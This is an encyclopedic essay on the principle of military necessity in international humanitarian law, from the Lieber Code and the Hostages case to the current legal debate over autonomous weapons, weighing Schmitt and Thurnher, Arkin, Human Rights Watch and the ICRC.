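# Military necessity in international humanitarian law and the debate over autonomous weapons

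## What military necessity permits and forbids

Military necessity is a principle of international humanitarian law (IHL), the body of law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It allows a party to a war to use the force it needs for a legitimate military purpose, unless IHL otherwise prohibits that force. American lawyers usually say "law of war" or "law of armed conflict" instead of IHL. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015, updated 2023), which gives the Pentagon's own legal views, treats the terms as broadly equivalent, though some lawyers exclude the law of neutrality from IHL.

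Much of the present argument over the principle concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. United Nations documents use the phrase "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. The definition covers a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles once the crew has switched it on, but not a drone whose pilot chooses each target by remote control. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon pushes to integrate AI into its weapons. Both supporters and opponents of such weapons appeal to military necessity.

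The principle works alongside several others:

- Humanity forbids suffering, injury or destruction that a legitimate military purpose does not need.
- Distinction obliges the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives.
- Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
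- Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.
- The ban on unnecessary suffering protects combatants. It covers weapons of a nature to injure them beyond what military advantage requires.
- A fighter is hors de combat, or out of the fight, after surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, and nobody may then attack that person.
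- The Martens clause keeps people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies.

### The Lieber Code

The classic definition of military necessity comes from the *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, which the Union government issued in April 1863, during the American Civil War. The document is better known as the Lieber Code, after the jurist Francis Lieber, who drafted it. The Code was a national regulation for Union troops, not a treaty, but it became the starting point for later law on military necessity, as the international lawyer Michael Schmitt explains in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* (2010).

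Article 14 of the Lieber Code sets two conditions for military necessity. First, a measure must be "indispensable for securing the ends of the war", not merely useful or convenient. These are the ends of the war as a whole, and under Article 68 they do not include killing the enemy, because destruction is a means to some object beyond the fighting. Second, the measure must be "lawful according to the modern law and usages of war". Because Lieber joined the two conditions with "and", a forbidden measure does not count as a military necessity, however much it might help.

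Article 15 lists what military necessity permits. Soldiers may kill or wound armed enemies, and may cause the deaths of other people when these are "incidentally unavoidable" in the fighting. (Schmitt's paraphrase has "avoidable", which reverses the meaning.) They may capture armed enemies and anyone important to the hostile government, destroy property, block roads and communications, withhold food from the enemy, and take what the army needs to live on from enemy country. They may also use deception if it does not break good faith. The article ends with a reminder that men who take up arms in a public war "do not cease on this account to be moral beings".

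Article 16 lists acts that military necessity does not permit. Some serve no military purpose, such as cruelty, which Lieber defined as inflicting suffering for its own sake or for revenge, and the "wanton devastation of a district". Others might serve a military purpose very well, since torture can be a way to get information and poison can kill an enemy garrison. The article still excludes torture to extort confessions and the use of poison "in any way". These acts fail Lieber's second condition, lawfulness, even when they are useful. The article closes by excluding any hostile act that makes the return to peace "unnecessarily difficult".

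The Lieber Code still allowed harsh measures. Under Article 17, an army could starve the enemy, "armed or unarmed", to hasten surrender. Under Article 18, a besieging army could drive civilians back into a town whose commander had expelled them to save food. Article 60 let a commander "in great straits" order his troops to give no quarter, meaning to take no prisoners. The measures that Lieber's definition permits therefore depend on the law at the time, and states have since prohibited much that was lawful in 1863.

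### Necessity and humanity in the early treaties

Five years after the Code, an international commission met in St Petersburg to consider a new bullet that exploded on hitting a soft target such as a human body. It produced the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (1868), usually called the St Petersburg Declaration. According to its preamble, the commission fixed the point where "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity".

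The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration states that the only legitimate object of states in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do this. On this reasoning, weapons that uselessly aggravate the sufferings of men already disabled, or make their death inevitable, go beyond that object, and using them would be contrary to the laws of humanity. The parties therefore gave up explosive and inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes, though only in wars among themselves, and only until a state outside the agreement joined the war.

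The Declaration's preamble describes necessity as yielding to humanity, which implies that the two conflict. But its argument involves no conflict, because an ordinary bullet already disables a soldier, so the prohibited bullets were unnecessary. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) credits the Declaration with three principles that remain valid: distinction, proportionality and the prohibition of unnecessary suffering. The text clearly contains the prohibition of unnecessary suffering, and its reference to military forces at least implies distinction, but it does not mention proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military gain.

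*Hague Convention IV* (1907), a general treaty on land warfare, aimed to diminish the evils of war "as far as military requirements permit". Its preamble, which states this aim, also includes a version of the Martens clause so that unforeseen cases would not be left to "the arbitrary judgment of military commanders". Article 23 of the annexed regulations forbids armies to use weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering" (paragraph e) or to destroy or seize enemy property unless this is "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war" (paragraph g).

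Article 23(d) of the Hague Regulations forbids a commander to declare that no quarter will be given, with no exception for necessity. The earlier Lieber Code had allowed a commander in great straits to refuse quarter. The Regulations keep an exception for enemy property, so a commander may still destroy a farmhouse when military necessity demands it.

### A permission, a limit and an exception

Much confusion about military necessity arises because people use the term for three different functions.

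Necessity is the reason the law permits force at all. In war, a soldier may kill an enemy soldier who has done nothing wrong personally, because armies cannot defeat each other otherwise. The same killing would be murder in peacetime. The Pentagon's *Manual* treats some acts, such as attacking enemy combatants and interning prisoners of war, as generally necessary by their nature, so a soldier does not have to prove the need for each shot.

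Necessity also limits force to what serves a military purpose. Once a wounded soldier can no longer fight, shooting him again achieves nothing, so necessity no longer permits it. Many lawyers attribute this limit to the principle of humanity instead. The *Manual* describes humanity as the "logical inverse" of necessity, since if the law justifies certain necessary actions, it prohibits certain unnecessary ones. Schmitt goes further and denies that necessity limits military operations in any sense, reversing the view he took in 1997. Which principle sets the limit makes no difference for the wounded soldier, but it matters more when the target is an able-bodied fighter whom troops could capture safely. Lawyers disagree about that case.

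Military necessity exempts an army from a rule only where the rule itself provides for that exception. Article 23(g) is the standard example, and Schmitt lists others. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 lets an occupying power destroy certain property where military operations make this "absolutely necessary". The 1954 Hague convention on cultural property allows a waiver where military necessity "imperatively requires" it.

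It is unsettled how much words like "imperative" demand. *Article 23(g) Imperative Military Necessity Imposes No Higher Standard*, a Lieber Institute post, argues that "imperative" adds nothing to ordinary military necessity. The *Manual* warns against confusing absolute or imperative necessity with mere convenience. The two positions are compatible, since ordinary necessity, on Lieber's definition, already requires more than convenience. But a commander who believes that "imperative" sets a higher standard has somewhat less room to burn a village.

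### Kriegsräson and the Hostages case

Before the First World War, some German writers held that necessity was an exception to every rule. Their slogan was *Kriegsräson geht vor Kriegsmanier*, roughly "necessity in war overrules the manner of warfare". According to Schmitt, the doctrine allowed an army to break the law when this was the only way to avoid severe danger or when obeying might jeopardise the ultimate objectives of the war.

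The German War Book, an official guide for officers, told them to study military history to guard against "excessive humanitarian notions" and to learn that true humanity often lay in the ruthless application of "certain severities". The judges at Nuremberg quoted the book at length, and this passage appears in the Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948). Lieber had written something similar in Article 29 of his Code, which holds that the more vigorously an army pursues a war, "the better it is for humanity". But in Article 14 he made lawfulness part of necessity itself, so vigour could never excuse breaking a rule.

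Percy Bordwell warned in 1908 that a generous reading of Kriegsräson would soon leave nothing of the laws of war. In 1921 the American statesman Elihu Root pointed to the German invasion of neutral Belgium, which the German chancellor had defended on grounds of necessity. Root objected that the army claiming the exception was also the sole judge of whether it applied, and that a law that works in this way "is no law at all". Schmitt writes that Kriegsräson never gained traction. This is true of international law, but it understates the doctrine's influence on German practice, which was the issue at the trial of Wilhelm List and other generals.

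That trial, *United States v. List*, ended in February 1948 and is usually called the Hostages case. The defendants, who had commanded German forces in the Balkans and Norway, pleaded military necessity for killing civilians and destroying towns and villages. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the American tribunal accepted that necessity permits a great deal of force, "subject to the laws of war", but rejected the plea: "Military necessity or expediency do not justify a violation of positive rules." It observed that the Hague articles protecting the lives and property of people under occupation contain no exception for necessity.

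List was in nearly the situation for which the German writers had designed their doctrine. He had too few troops to control the resistance, and Berlin refused him reinforcements and demanded harsher measures against the population. The tribunal replied that an army must follow the rules even if this led to "the loss of a battle or even a war". It said List could lawfully have registered suspects, imposed curfews and punished those who attacked his troops. If that failed, he could have limited his operations or withdrawn. The tribunal sentenced him to life imprisonment.

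The same judges also held that an occupier could lawfully shoot hostages as a last resort and under strict conditions. The Commission's commentators noted that the tribunal had not considered the Allied instruments that listed the killing of hostages as a war crime. The Fourth Geneva Convention settled the matter the following year by banning hostage-taking outright.

One part of the case had the opposite outcome. Lothar Rendulic commanded the German army in Lapland in the autumn of 1944, when Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and demanded that German troops leave within fourteen days. Two of his corps spent three months fighting their way out over about 1,000 kilometres of bad roads. In October Berlin recalled his four best mountain divisions, roughly half his strength. He knew the Russians could pursue him by land and had ships to land troops behind him. Cold and short days made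 air reconnaissance almost impossible. Rendulic ordered the evacuation of the Norwegian province of Finnmark and the destruction of its housing, roads, bridges and ports. The Russians never followed in the strength he had feared, and the damage was still visible three years later.

The tribunal acknowledged that, in retrospect, one could well conclude that the destruction had been unnecessary, but it declined to decide the point. The judges asked only whether Rendulic had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" on the conditions as they appeared to him at the time. They found that he had and acquitted him on this charge, but they convicted him on three other counts and sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

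Under the resulting standard, which American lawyers call the Rendulic Rule, a commander's assessment of necessity must be made in good faith on the information available at the time, and nobody may judge it by what came to light later. The tribunal excused a mistake about the facts, after Rendulic had weighed "all the factors and existing possibilities", but it did not excuse mistakes about the law. His honest belief mattered only because Article 23(g) contains an exception for necessity. When Rendulic argued that Italian officers executed by the Germans at Split had been unlawful fighters, the tribunal examined the officers' legal status, rejected his argument, and called the executions an act of vengeance.

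### Three accounts of how necessity relates to the rules

Everyone now agrees that necessity does not override a rule. Lawyers disagree about why.

The *Manual* defines military necessity as the principle that justifies all measures "needed to defeat the enemy as quickly and efficiently as possible" unless the law of war prohibits them. This definition has the same structure as Lieber's, but "needed" for a quick and efficient victory is a looser test than "indispensable", and the *Manual* adds that commanders may consider the demands of the whole war when they apply it. The *Manual* also reasons that because states wrote the rules with the demands of war in mind, a prohibition can be read as their decision that the conduct is "militarily unnecessary per se". On this account, a soldier who pleads necessity for a forbidden act is wrong about what is necessary.

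Schmitt describes every rule of international humanitarian law as a compromise that states have already struck between necessity and humanity. Where a treaty rule exists, neither principle justifies departing from it unless the rule itself allows this. His example is a special forces unit that captures a soldier behind enemy lines. The unit cannot take the prisoner along, and if it lets him go he will raise the alarm. Killing him would save the mission, but the law forbids it, so the unit must go back with him or tie him up in a way that lets him eventually get free. Schmitt insists that "No adjustment is permissible," though he concedes that this result may seem irrational.

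The example fits Schmitt's account better than the Pentagon's. Killing that prisoner is not unnecessary in any ordinary sense, and it seems more candid to say that states banned a useful act and accepted the military disadvantage.

In Schmitt's view, only states can change the balance between military necessity and humanity. A general may not set a rule aside because it is inconvenient, and a court or humanitarian organisation may not tighten one because it seems too permissive. Schmitt worries that actors other than states have been pushing the balance towards humanity. The British scholar Françoise Hampson had a related concern. According to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* (2025), she thought it "counter-productive" to interpret the law so strictly that lawful fighting becomes impossible, since people would fight anyway. The idea of a balance is now standard, and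 diplomats use a version of it in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

The legal scholar Nobuo Hayashi questions the assumption that military necessity and humanity are always opposed. The notes for a seminar in Oslo, CILRAP's *Is Military Necessity Always Opposed to Humanity?* (2010), describe this opposition as "a powerful notion" that numerous commentators had repeated the year before. In *Military necessity*, a doctoral thesis that preceded a 2020 book, Hayashi (2017) examines how states take both principles into account when they make rules, and concludes that the two need not conflict. Necessity only tolerates acts and does not require them, so a commander who refrains from an act that humanity condemns satisfies humanity without violating necessity. The two principles often support the same rule, as they did with the 1868 ban on exploding bullets.

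In Schmitt's example of the captured soldier, this means that the unit breaks no principle by giving up its mission. The point is useful because it shows that no legal duty ever forces a soldier to choose between necessity and humanity. But the practical conflict remains. The unit still loses something it wanted, and states still had to decide, when they wrote the rule, that the prisoner's life was worth more than the mission. Schmitt's idea of compromise describes that decision well enough.

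Hayashi's *Contextualizing Military Necessity* also names the opposite of the German doctrine. "Counter-Kriegsräson" is the claim that conduct no rule forbids becomes unlawful merely because it was unnecessary. Hayashi rejects both doctrines. Once states have settled a question in a rule, neither necessity nor a lack of it reopens the question.

### Necessity and military advantage

Military necessity differs from military advantage, though people often treat them as the same thing. Necessity explains why armies may attack certain kinds of target, while advantage is what an attacker expects to gain from a particular attack, and it can be large or small. The term "military advantage" appears in particular rules, above all the proportionality rule of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. That rule bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians would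 be excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Suppose an army wants to destroy a railway bridge that the enemy uses to move ammunition. Military necessity is why the bridge can be a target at all. To count as a military objective, it must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The attacker must then take precautions. If hitting another stretch of the line would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians, the army must choose that target instead. Finally, the attack must satisfy the rule of proportionality. If a train full of refugees is standing on the bridge, the commander must weigh the likely deaths against what destroying the bridge now would achieve. The general need to win the war can't settle that comparison, because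 it applies equally to every attack.

Schmitt points out that even minor civilian harm can rule out an attack that gains very little, while extensive harm can be lawful if the military gain is considerable. A 1987 commentary published by the ICRC held that civilian losses should never be extensive, but Schmitt finds no basis for this in the treaty or in practice. The word "excessive" supports him, because harm can only be excessive relative to something else.

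American doctrine draws a less firm boundary between military advantage and necessity. According to the *Manual*, a commander assessing the military advantage of an attack may consider "the entire war strategy", not only the tactical gain. There is good reason to allow this, since a feint at one beach may achieve nothing there but bring a decisive advantage at another. But the more broadly commanders assess advantage, the more it resembles necessity and the less the words "concrete and direct" limit what counts. The *Manual* describes these judgments as often "difficult and subjective". It adds that states kept the word "proportionality" out of their treaties on the law of war because it might suggest that a precise comparison is possible.

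## Arguments from necessity for autonomous weapons

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that armies need them, that existing law permits them, and that they could reduce harm to civilians. Not all supporters mention military necessity, and those who do often mean only that the weapons would be useful. Lieber's definition was stricter, since a measure had to be indispensable.

### Speed, jamming and risk to troops

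In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught law at the US Naval War College, predicted that operational realities would lead the United States to stop requiring a person to approve each lethal attack. Remote control needs a large staff, and they cited an estimate of at least 55 people for a single Predator drone. It also depends on a communications link, which an enemy can jam or hack. Combat may also become too fast for human operators.

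The argument from speed is strongest for defence against missiles. Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in about 44 seconds, so an officer who needs 10 seconds to decide whether to fire at it has enough time. But if eight missiles arrive together and the officer considers them one at a time, the decisions take 80 seconds, and the officer will have dealt with only four missiles when they reach the ship. A second officer would cut the total to 40 seconds, leaving about four seconds to shoot down the last missiles.

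An automatic mode solves the problem because one decision to switch it on covers all eight missiles. The officer can then spend the 44 seconds watching for errors and stop the system if a radar track turns out to be an airliner.

Armed forces have used such systems for many years. Crews can program the US Navy's Phalanx gun to engage incoming missiles according to their speed and altitude. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, can run automatically under an operator's supervision. Schmitt and Thurnher report that the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, since revised, let supervised weapons select and engage targets to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but not select humans as targets. Uses outside the policy needed approval from senior officials.

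The missile example does not justify sending out a weapon to search for people. The 44-second limit comes from the enemy's missile, whereas an army hunting infantry can usually choose when to attack and wait while someone checks the target. A missile also remains a military objective until it lands, but a soldier may surrender or collapse from wounds, and the person the sensors detect may be a farmer. Some human targets are fleeting, and a patrol may disappear into a wood before anyone can approve an attack. Losing that chance is a real disadvantage, but it is hard to call the attack indispensable if the army can find the patrol again.

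Schmitt and Thurnher argue more broadly that a force without fully autonomous weapons will always react more slowly than an enemy that has them, and so will lose the initiative. This forecast may prove right, but it fits best where machines fight machines, and an army could win that kind of fight without letting its weapons select people as targets.

Jamming is a better reason for autonomy in attack. When an enemy jams the link to a remotely piloted drone, the pilot loses control of it, perhaps in the last seconds before impact. With terminal guidance, one remedy, the pilot chooses a target while the link still works, and the drone then locks on and completes the attack alone. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not treat "locking on" to a pre-defined target as enough to make a weapon autonomous. Terminal guidance can therefore overcome some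 jamming without letting the weapon choose what to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 policy similarly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves after losing contact with their operators.

Jamming supports full autonomy only when a drone loses its link before the pilot has found a target. The drone must then turn back, crash or select a target itself. But electronic warfare also makes that autonomy less trustworthy. The ICRC points out that enemies may hack autonomous weapons or spoof them by feeding false signals to their sensors. It considers these weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

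Current practice mostly follows the defensive pattern. According to the same ICRC paper, first published in October 2025, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. An operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. The main exception is the land mine, which the ICRC regards as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon and which armies have used far less carefully. The paper also reports growing military interest in swarms and in loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. So there is good evidence that armed forces find autonomy useful against incoming missiles, but much less evidence that they need it to find and attack people.

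Reducing risk to one's own troops is a legitimate military aim, and Schmitt and Thurnher find no rule that obliges attackers to accept danger. But remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots out of danger, so the argument supports autonomous weapons over other uncrewed weapons only where remote control fails or exposes its operators. Some commentators would also count the attacking force's safety as military advantage in the proportionality test, which could make higher civilian losses lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher disagree, and consider troop safety only when assessing which precautions are feasible.

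The Canberra Working Group's *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (2020), by scholars and practitioners who met in Australia, is one of the few texts to use the term "military necessity" when discussing autonomous weapons. The group accepts autonomy that produces decisions of at least equal quality more quickly, or that achieves a result when an enemy has cut off other forms of control. It adds that how long a weapon may run by itself depends partly on military necessity. But the group also requires users to keep the risk within what they can reasonably foresee, so necessity can justify a longer run only within that limit.

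Military pressure leads many people to regard autonomous weapons as more or less inevitable. *Robots and Respect* describes at least three military or technological pressures towards weapons that can kill autonomously, the first of which concerns communications. These pressures may well explain why states will build such weapons, but the prediction that states will build them is not a legal or moral reason to allow it.

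### The argument from legal permission

Schmitt and Thurnher mainly argue that most autonomous weapons would already be lawful, and that a special ban therefore has no legal basis. They think critics confuse whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. A rifle, for example, is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can use it to murder a prisoner.

The ban on unnecessary suffering concerns the injury a weapon causes, not the way it finds its target. A bullet does the same damage whether a soldier or a computer program fired it. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if nobody could aim it at a military target in its intended circumstances of use, or if nobody could control its effects. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the inaccurate SCUD missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could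 lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an army could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert with an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers. An autonomous weapon intended for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not make that distinction.

Schmitt and Thurnher did not expect machines to judge military advantage well in the near future. In their account, people still make that judgment, but in advance. Programmers might, for example, allow an attack on a tank only if the weapon calculates that no more than one civilian would die, a limit they consider generally reasonable in intense fighting. A commander who thinks the limit is too high in the circumstances must not use the weapon. Because civilians move, the decision to launch the weapon becomes harder to defend the longer it operates after someone last adjusted its settings.

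The campaign group Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could not respect military necessity, giving the example of a robot that keeps attacking a person who can no longer fight. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that necessity has "little or no independent valence" here. They regard it as a principle behind the rules, not a further rule that a weapon must satisfy. The rules on people hors de combat, military objectives and proportionality already forbid the attacks that a separate test of necessity would prohibit.

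They add that the weapons would pass a necessity test anyway, because they are "valuable militarily" in some situations. They quote Lieber's definition in a footnote, but their own test requires only that a weapon be useful, and much equipment is useful to an army that could win without it.

This gap barely weakens their legal conclusion. If necessity is not a separate rule, a lawful weapon does not have to be indispensable, and Hayashi likewise denies that conduct becomes unlawful merely because it was unnecessary. But the weapon is then permitted because no rule prohibits it, and necessity adds almost nothing to that permission. In *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020), a statement to the UN talks, the United States takes a similar approach by denying that IHL requires "human control" as such.

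The fact that the law permits a weapon today also does not show that states should keep it lawful. Exploding bullets were lawful before states renounced them in 1868. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore have to argue against a new ban on policy grounds. They called it premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, and they found only one contemporary case of states banning a weapon before armies fielded it, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. They say states gave up little by accepting that ban, because lasers that blind temporarily can generally do the same job. Their point about timing is weaker now than it was in 2013, since the ICRC describes the deployment of weapons with increasingly autonomous functions as "a fact of contemporary conflicts".

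*Out of the Loop* draws its strictest limit on autonomous weapons from the duty to take precautions. A commander may use an autonomous weapon only if no other readily available weapon would achieve the objective with less harm to civilians. The commander need not choose a less harmful weapon if it would lower the chance of success or put its operator at significant risk. This test is closer to Lieber's standard of "indispensable" measures than anything Schmitt and Thurnher say about necessity itself.

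Operational need matters legally when it limits the commander's alternatives. If the enemy has jammed every remotely piloted drone, they are no longer a real alternative, and the commander may turn to an autonomous weapon. But the other rules still apply. If the expected civilian deaths are excessive, the attack is unlawful even when the commander has no other weapon, just as List's shortage of troops did not excuse the killing of civilians.

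### The argument from reduced harm

According to *Programmed to Obey* (2025), supporters often claim that autonomous weapons could outperform those that people operate and cause less suffering and less harm to civilians. The best-known defender of this claim is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who gives six reasons for it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Machines do not need to protect themselves, so they can hold their fire when unsure. They could have better sensors than people, feel no anger or fear, and avoid fitting new information to a mistaken first impression. They could also combine information from more sources more quickly, and report crimes by the soldiers who fight beside them.

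Arkin's argument relates to military necessity through self-protection. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot a driver who fails to stop, because waiting could be fatal. A machine could wait, since the army would risk only a piece of equipment, and a driver who proved harmless would not have to die.

Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or unnecessarily damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. The survey is good evidence that soldiers fail, but it did not measure how well machines would do, and Arkin had tested his own prototype only in simulation.

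He also cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Schmitt and Thurnher note that the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew believed it was descending to attack. But an autonomous weapon would also have had to identify the aircraft as civilian.

Arkin's main argument for autonomous weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* is based on humanity, and necessity plays only a small part. He mentions necessity as a condition, saying that armies must use such weapons only when military necessity exists. He lists the military benefits separately, including faster responses and fewer friendly casualties, and treats them as matters of efficiency.

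The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks, never uses the phrase "military necessity". It describes "a convergence between military effectiveness and humanitarian protection", on the ground that indiscriminate force wastes resources as well as lives. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge for seven years in hundreds of sorties before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper lists five ways in which new technology could protect civilians:

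- weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves
- software that helps commanders to notice civilians
- better estimates of what an attack will do
- automated functions for finding, tracking and engaging targets
- less need for troops to return fire immediately in self-defence

Many of the paper's examples do not involve a machine that selects targets. A person chooses what a laser-guided bomb will hit, and software that searches drone video for civilians can inform a human decision. Two examples are more relevant: a cluster bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find tanks, and a gun that intercepts rockets and mortar shells, which gives soldiers time to consider their response instead of firing back at once. These two examples support autonomy against vehicles and projectiles, but the paper has no comparable example of a weapon that selects people as targets.

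In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood accepts the supporters' premises but draws the opposite conclusion. If a machine can aim better than any sniper and approach an enemy without needing to protect itself, there is little need for it to kill, so a lethal version would inflict unnecessary harm. This argument depends on the same optimistic premises and also assumes that precise machines could stop soldiers without killing them. It is still a fair challenge to anyone who claims such precision but wants the machines to be lethal.

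### A duty to use autonomous weapons

Arkin (2015) suggests that if autonomous weapons succeeded in saving civilians, this "could result in a moral requirement" to use them. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that using precision-guided weapons in cities is a moral imperative. He would limit autonomous weapons to narrow missions alongside soldiers in intense wars between states, and would not use them in counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. He supports a moratorium until research has shown a benefit. One of his suggested missions is clearing rooms, which is an odd choice because civilians may be hiding in them.

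The rule on precautions could legally require a commander to use an autonomous weapon. Suppose a commander plans to destroy an enemy headquarters. Artillery would probably kill ten civilians, an autonomous weapon four and a remotely piloted drone two, with equal chances of success and equal risk to the commander's troops. If all three are available, the commander must choose the drone. If the enemy has jammed it, the commander must choose the autonomous weapon over the artillery, provided that four deaths would not be excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher use a similar comparison to argue against a ban, because a ban would leave that commander with only the artillery. But the duty covers only weapons the commander can feasibly use, and does not by itself oblige a state to buy autonomous weapons.

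The supposed gain from autonomous weapons depends on what they are compared with. *Beyond the Ban* describes much of the legal debate as one between "techno-pessimists", who think autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with IHL, and "techno-optimists", who think they will and that they can make war less violent. The paper itself compares the weapons with human soldiers. They could also be compared with a remote operator, who has no need to shoot in self-defence either, or with a soldier who has the same sensors and good software. Arkin himself mentions systems that would give soldiers ethical advice. Where these alternatives are available, autonomous weapons have to outperform them too, not just a tired and frightened infantryman.

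Commanders can also decide not to attack. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the UN talks take place, adopted eleven guiding principles. Principle (h) calls for states to consider how autonomous weapons technologies might help in "upholding compliance with IHL". *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, objects that commanders can always comply already, because they can cancel, suspend or change an attack. It adds that the states supporting the principle would not usually admit that their commanders are breaking the law now.

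Article 36 accepts that a new weapon might pose less risk to civilians than existing ones, but criticizes the principle for omitting this comparison. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), another statement to the talks, the United States interprets principle (h) as recognizing that the technology can support compliance, and again names no alternative for comparison.

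Article 36 is right that no commander needs an autonomous weapon to obey the law. But a commander who obeys the law by calling off an attack may lose the battle, and a less harmful weapon might allow the commander to fight it lawfully. Article 36's objection is weakest in missile defence, where a crew that chooses not to shoot may be killed.

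## Arguments from necessity against autonomous weapons

Opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to military necessity. Some argue that a machine cannot judge whether force is still necessary at the moment it fires. Others hold that troops may use only as much force against an enemy as the situation requires. Still others warn that armies will be unable to do without these weapons once they have them.

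### The sentry and the wounded intruder

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, treats military necessity as a subjective judgement that depends on the situation, much like proportionality. Its example is a robot sentry that has just shot an intruder. The man is now on the ground in one of four conditions:

- The blast knocked him over without hurting him.
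- He is pretending to be hurt.
- He has a slight wound, and guards could detain him if they acted quickly.
- He has a serious wound and no longer poses a threat.

The sentry would find it difficult to tell which, Human Rights Watch argues, and might shoot him again unnecessarily.

Suppose the intruder is an enemy soldier. If a serious wound has left him defenceless, he is hors de combat and nobody may shoot him. If he is unhurt or faking a wound, he is normally still a lawful target unless he surrenders. A slightly wounded soldier is the hard case, because he can still fight but guards could take him alive.

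Human Rights Watch lists necessity among the "rules" that protect civilians. In his first reply, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, Schmitt (2013) objected that necessity is not a separate rule, and he relied only on the rules about military objectives and proportionality to serve the purpose of necessity. He and Thurnher repeated the objection three months later.

But neither rule protects the man on the ground, because the definition of a military objective that Schmitt cites concerns objects and proportionality concerns civilians. The later article added the rule on people hors de combat, which does protect him. It also softened Schmitt's claim that necessity has "no independent valence", changing "no" to "little or no".

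With that addition, Schmitt is right about the legal category. But the correction does little to weaken Human Rights Watch's argument, because it can say instead that the sentry could not reliably obey the rule on people hors de combat, and the danger to the wounded man is the same. In later work, Human Rights Watch discusses the necessity of an attack under human rights law, which allows lethal force only as a last resort. For armed conflict, it refers to distinction and proportionality.

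It is hard in practice to recognise when a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC points out that wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy line to surrender and get medical care. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. Even states disagree about the white flag, which some read as surrender and others as a request to talk.

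Engineers could prevent some of these mistakes by programming the sentry to hold its fire after the first hit unless the intruder stands up or raises a weapon. This would still endanger a wounded man who struggled to his feet. It would be better for a guard to watch through the sentry's camera and decide whether to fire again. Speed is a weak reason for autonomy once the intruder is lying on the ground, unless he is about to detonate a bomb.

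Human judgement also fails. Schmitt recalls that in 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. The law requires soldiers to act reasonably, not perfectly, and he sees no reason to ask more of machines. This is a fair answer to anyone who opposes the sentry merely because it would make mistakes, but it does not help a commander who has good reason to think the sentry cannot recognise surrender at all.

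### Judging every strike in advance

IHL binds the people who use weapons. The ICRC notes that the treaty rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. A robotic sentry cannot itself break the law, so the legal question is whether the commander may switch it on, given what it can and cannot recognise.

When an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a person or object, the ICRC considers this an attack that began when someone activated the weapon. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but compares the situation to a 1996 protocol on mines, under which several of the usual rules on attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, users must assess every possible strike beforehand, across the whole area and period in which the weapon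 is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

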